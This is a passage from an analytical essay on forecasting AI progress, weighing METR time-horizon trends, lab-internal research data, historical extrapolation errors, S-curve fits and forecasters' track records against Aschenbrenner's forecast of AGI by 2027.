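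In the example above, 2.9 of the 4.8 points between GPT-4 and o3 lie in the flat stretch. If those points were not counted, the index would have risen by 0.9 a year before o3 and 2.4 a year after it, which is an acceleration rather than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's result makes it harder to say how much ability the exponential growth in measured horizons represents, though they do not dispute that this growth occurred.

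The growth rate is also less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those timings through METR's calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

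Forecasters can predict when a model will first pass a particular test without knowing whether the steps towards it are equal. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast can also be checked by whether developers have built a system that does an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027.

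The measurement problem therefore undermines his reason for the date, which was that one more jump of the same size would be enough, but it does not refute the forecast itself. To replace that reason, a forecaster needs a test on which some known score reliably indicates the ability to do research, and time horizons are the leading candidate.

### What time horizons leave out

Marcus has criticised METR's graph since 2025. His *The latest AI scaling graph* rejected an extrapolation, then circulating online, that AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks longer than an hour within 12 months. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could complete tasks of about 16 hours with 50% success, which caused widespread alarm. Marcus conceded in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors". He objected that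 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. He guessed that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs.

METR's curve gives a rough estimate of how much the 50% success threshold matters. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, then 16 hours at 50% corresponds to about 3 hours at 80%, half an hour at 95%, and under 5 minutes at 99%. In the version of the curve with one $\beta$ for all models, which predicts unseen results better than METR's original, all horizons grow at the same rate. At one doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would reach 16 hours about nine months after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon would reach it more than two and a half years after. The 99% estimate is the least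 trustworthy, because a few faulty tasks can distort the far end of the curve. Still, Marcus is right that the standard of reliability could determine whether a milestone arrives before or after 2027.

His point about tools is a weaker objection to the forecast, since Aschenbrenner counts tools as "unhobbling" and expected gains from them. It does count against using METR's graph to measure the return on compute. The graph's horizontal axis shows release dates, and the calculation does not use compute.

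The restriction to software is a serious limit, because METR has found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must operate a computer by sight. AI research is mostly done in code, so this weakness may not matter much to Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI. Weak judgment would matter more, because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Abilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its researchers considered none of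 them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Judgment is nevertheless improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Two verbal ratings also don't provide a slope to extrapolate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Developers have the same difficulty in training, because the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear.

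### Benchmarks against work inside the labs

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with records of real work from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the horizons he extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

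Naam also estimated that the best model of 1 September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's models reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each lab's record with the horizon predicted for the same model.

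Even these figures are not quite comparable. Naam derives the benchmark figure by converting a model's ECI score into the horizon that METR would be expected to find. For the OpenAI figure, nobody timed a person doing the work. OpenAI explained in its September report that it used estimated human time as a proxy for difficulty, had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. METR's tasks also come with full instructions, while a researcher's request may be vague or rely on colleagues' unwritten knowledge. Real research is like that, so part of the gap is what Naam wants to measure. Human help has the opposite effect to vague requests, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in OpenAI's September data needed at least one intervention.

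Naam's addendum discusses three criticisms, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This criticism has some merit, since mathematics raises GPT-6 Astra's overall score above its software engineering score, but only by two points.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead of the other labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's and made METR redact the most compelling evidence. But a lead at Anthropic could not explain why OpenAI's models fall so far short of the horizons predicted for them.

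The third criticism, that some requests are impossible, has more force. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. If they also complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small correction to that rate changes the 80% horizon a lot. If one request in ten was impossible, refitting the curve to the rest raises the horizon from 12 minutes to about 30 and lowers Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to 13. If METR's horizons are also too long by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the ratio is still nearly 6.

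With a doubling every four months, a sixfold gap amounts to ten months of progress and a 33-fold gap to twenty. Either would matter to a forecast with a deadline at the end of 2027, but a constant gap would only delay the milestone. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons. Four months is a short record, and it included OpenAI's security restrictions on its own research. If the pattern continues, though, benchmark trends will be a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job.

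Ability also varies by type of task, which an average horizon hides. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that score highest on the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

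## How well such lines have predicted

Nobody can score Aschenbrenner's forecast until the end of 2027. But for decades people have made forecasts by extending straight lines on log plots, and enough of those forecasts have reached their target dates to show how large the errors usually are.

### Errors in forecasts of technology costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they took past years as starting points, projected the cost up to 20 years ahead using the average rate of change over the previous five years, and compared the result with the actual cost. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

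In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shocks. If $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock, a forecast $\tau$ years ahead from $m$ years of data has an expected squared error of about

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term grows because shocks accumulate, and the second because any error in the estimated slope puts the forecast further off every year. More data shrink the second term but not the first. The actual errors grew with $\tau$ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this.

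They applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 after their price had fallen about 10% a year for 33 years. For a forecast of the 2030 price, $K$ is 0.15, $\tau$ is 17 and the bracket comes to 25.8. The typical error is 0.15 × √25.8, or 0.76 in natural logarithms, and the correction for runs raises it to 1.03, which is a factor of 2.8 in either direction. The central forecast is $0.15 per watt, with a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

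The same formula gives a rough estimate of the error in Aschenbrenner's compute line, which extended about 15 years of data by three and a half years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also do so more erratically, with $K$ equal to about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement. If training compute follows that pattern, $K$ is about 0.9, and the typical error by the end of 2027 is 1 OOM, or two years of growth, on forecast growth of 1.75 OOMs. The comparison is loose because training compute is something labs choose to buy rather than a cost. So far the error has been much smaller, with the largest known run of 2026 only about 0.2 OOM below the line.

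These error rates make extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. They dropped 13 technologies on this basis, including nuclear power, whose costs rose.

Aschenbrenner suggests counting orders of magnitude of effort instead of calendar years. Cost forecasters similarly plot cost against cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on production and forecasts based on time usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Changing the horizontal axis therefore does little to prevent bad forecasts.

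### Two trends that slowed

Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 MHz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, clock speeds would have passed 600 GHz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 GHz, lower by a factor of 100. Chip designers had kept heat under control by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, and by the mid-2000s they could not lower it much further. They could still fit more transistors on a chip, which they used to build several processor cores side by side, so a forecast of transistor counts would have done well.

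The other example concerns training compute, the quantity that Aschenbrenner extended. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had risen 300,000-fold, reaching about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP with the Go program AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The slope was 1.06 OOMs a year, twice Aschenbrenner's. Extending it to GPT-4's release in March 2023 adds 5.7 OOMs and gives about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the trend overshot by a factor of roughly 4,000.

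The slowdown was visible by 2020, when GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied more than 500 times as much. A likely reason is that researchers in 2012 were training on one or two graphics cards, so labs could increase spending thousands of times over before the sums became large. Much of the straight line, which covered more than 5 orders of magnitude, recorded this one-time catch-up, so it was weaker evidence than it had looked.

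### A trend that sped up

METR's time horizons have grown faster than their earlier trend. Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have quickened in 2024. The best model then had a horizon of about 50 minutes. At that rate, the longest horizon would have reached just under 3 hours by February 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours. Even the lower end of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the old trend.

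Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for time horizons at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but concluded that progress was only a little faster than before. A few months later *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised estimates, reported tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, settled on a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

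Part of the change came from METR revising its tasks, because the revised set produced a steeper trend than the old one. But correcting for the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found would make the acceleration larger.

The table extends three of these rates from the 50-minute horizon of early 2025, counting eight hours as a working day.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 |
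|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 24 hours (3 working days) |
| 4.4 months | 6.5-fold | 170 hours (1 working month) |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 580 hours (3.5 working months) |

The acceleration counts against the method of extending straight lines. People extend a line without knowing what drives it because its slope has held for years and will probably hold for a few more, but this slope changed. A forecaster who cannot explain why the growth rate doubled has no good reason to rule out that it will halve. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Critics were right that the trend might bend, but a steeper line reaches any given level sooner, so the change supports Aschenbrenner's conclusion that timelines are short.

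### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-curve, such as

$$h(t) = \frac{H}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where $H$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the midpoint and $k$ is the early growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is so large that the 1 barely matters, and the formula becomes $He^{k(t-t_0)}$, an ordinary exponential. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 10% below the exponential. With a seven-month doubling time, the midpoint is then still 22 months away. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is far too wide to show a 10% shortfall.

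Early data also cannot show where the ceiling is, because doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint seven months later leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 9 February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025, and put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and the best horizons at that date were a little under two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which was released the same month as the paper, was three times that ceiling.

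Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison of the S-curve with METR's exponential was unfair. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for the exponential, but they had fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Minimising raw errors gives the newest models most of the weight, because missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds far more to the total error than missing a four-minute horizon by half.

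Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which multiplies an S-curve for an AI's base abilities by a term that includes another S-curve for reasoning. The midpoints of the two curves fell in November 2024 and June 2026. This model stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. It has also predicted badly, since measured horizons were several times above that exponential by February, and Newsroom America reports that METR still found exponential gains on some tasks in November. Ge and colleagues had offered the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and warned that they had tested the model only on the data used to fit it.

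The critics' explanation of growth has held up better than their dates. If AI abilities are a product of several S-curves, the slopes of those curves add on a log plot. Each slope starts at its highest and shrinks to zero, so the total slope can only fall unless a new technology adds another curve. Reasoning models did so in September 2024, and time horizons then grew faster. On this account, continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs continuing to arrive. The faster pretraining gains that OpenAI reported after February 2026 may be one, but past breakthroughs do not guarantee that the next will arrive in time to sustain the trend.

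### The record of forecasters

Defenders of extrapolation can point out that people who doubted fast progress have often been wrong. In August 2021, forecasters recruited by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, would rise from about 7% to 13% by mid-2022. Google's Minerva model scored 50%. This is better evidence against the forecasters' judgment than for extrapolation, because MATH was only months old and had no trend to extend.

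Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a more direct test. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with an 80th percentile of 40. In February, Opus 4.6 got halfway to her median and solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. That led Cotra to guess that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the rest of the year's progress. METR's estimates had still not passed her original median in May, when it put Claude Mythos at 16 hours.

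The writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that over 18 months, the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd included his own wrong forecasts.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
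|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd attributes many of his errors to hedging. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Extending the recent line would have been more accurate, which is good evidence for the method. But the same rule would have failed badly in 2018, when training compute had also been rising steeply and hedging would have helped.

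The scored questions are not a random sample. Most concern revenue or tests that labs work hard to pass. They also cover a single period in which progress sped up, so anyone relying on older trends was bound to underestimate progress on many questions at once. Because these misses share a cause, they are much weaker evidence than the same number of misses from different decades.

More aggressive forecasters overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. However, OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction.

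Todd judged company leaders to be only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. If Aschenbrenner's forecast slips by the same number of months, AGI would arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. If it slips in the same proportion, the range would extend to about the end of 2034. Todd's record covers only 18 months, so it contains no forecasts as long as Aschenbrenner's that could show which way of applying the rule is right.

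Success on these questions also doesn't carry over directly to AGI. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but a model can be useful long before it can replace a researcher. Most of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and Naam found far shorter horizons in the labs' own work. Mathematics is the best evidence that the gains go beyond tests. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd recalls that Marcus had dismissed a forecast of such progress by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy". The solution is original work, though others can still check a proof.

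### Forecasts that include AI's effect on research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now relies less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need before a company could replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his own estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

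The August medians for automated coding ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expected a more demanding milestone in 2027, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

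Their main evidence was METR's investigation at Anthropic. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, or about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

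Doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger speed-up in the research itself. Aschenbrenner's two trends, in physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, each add 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. If physical compute keeps its pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to bring the total to 2 OOMs a year. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI does not multiply that compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and compute matter equally and so squares the figure, which means a threefold gain takes nine times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up.

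Better models speed up the research that produces the next models, so a forecast that includes this feedback curves upward on a log plot. Unlike simple extrapolation, it gives a reason for the slope to change, but that reason is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and in those the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. That date comes from simulations at the extreme end of the model's range, and the model had just made a large error. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts much shorter timelines but is less sure that progress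 will keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could slow it later.

The group still uses plain extrapolation alongside the feedback model. A linear extension of the recent, faster rate of progress puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. An exponential extension of staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work puts it in mid-2028, after Aschenbrenner's deadline.
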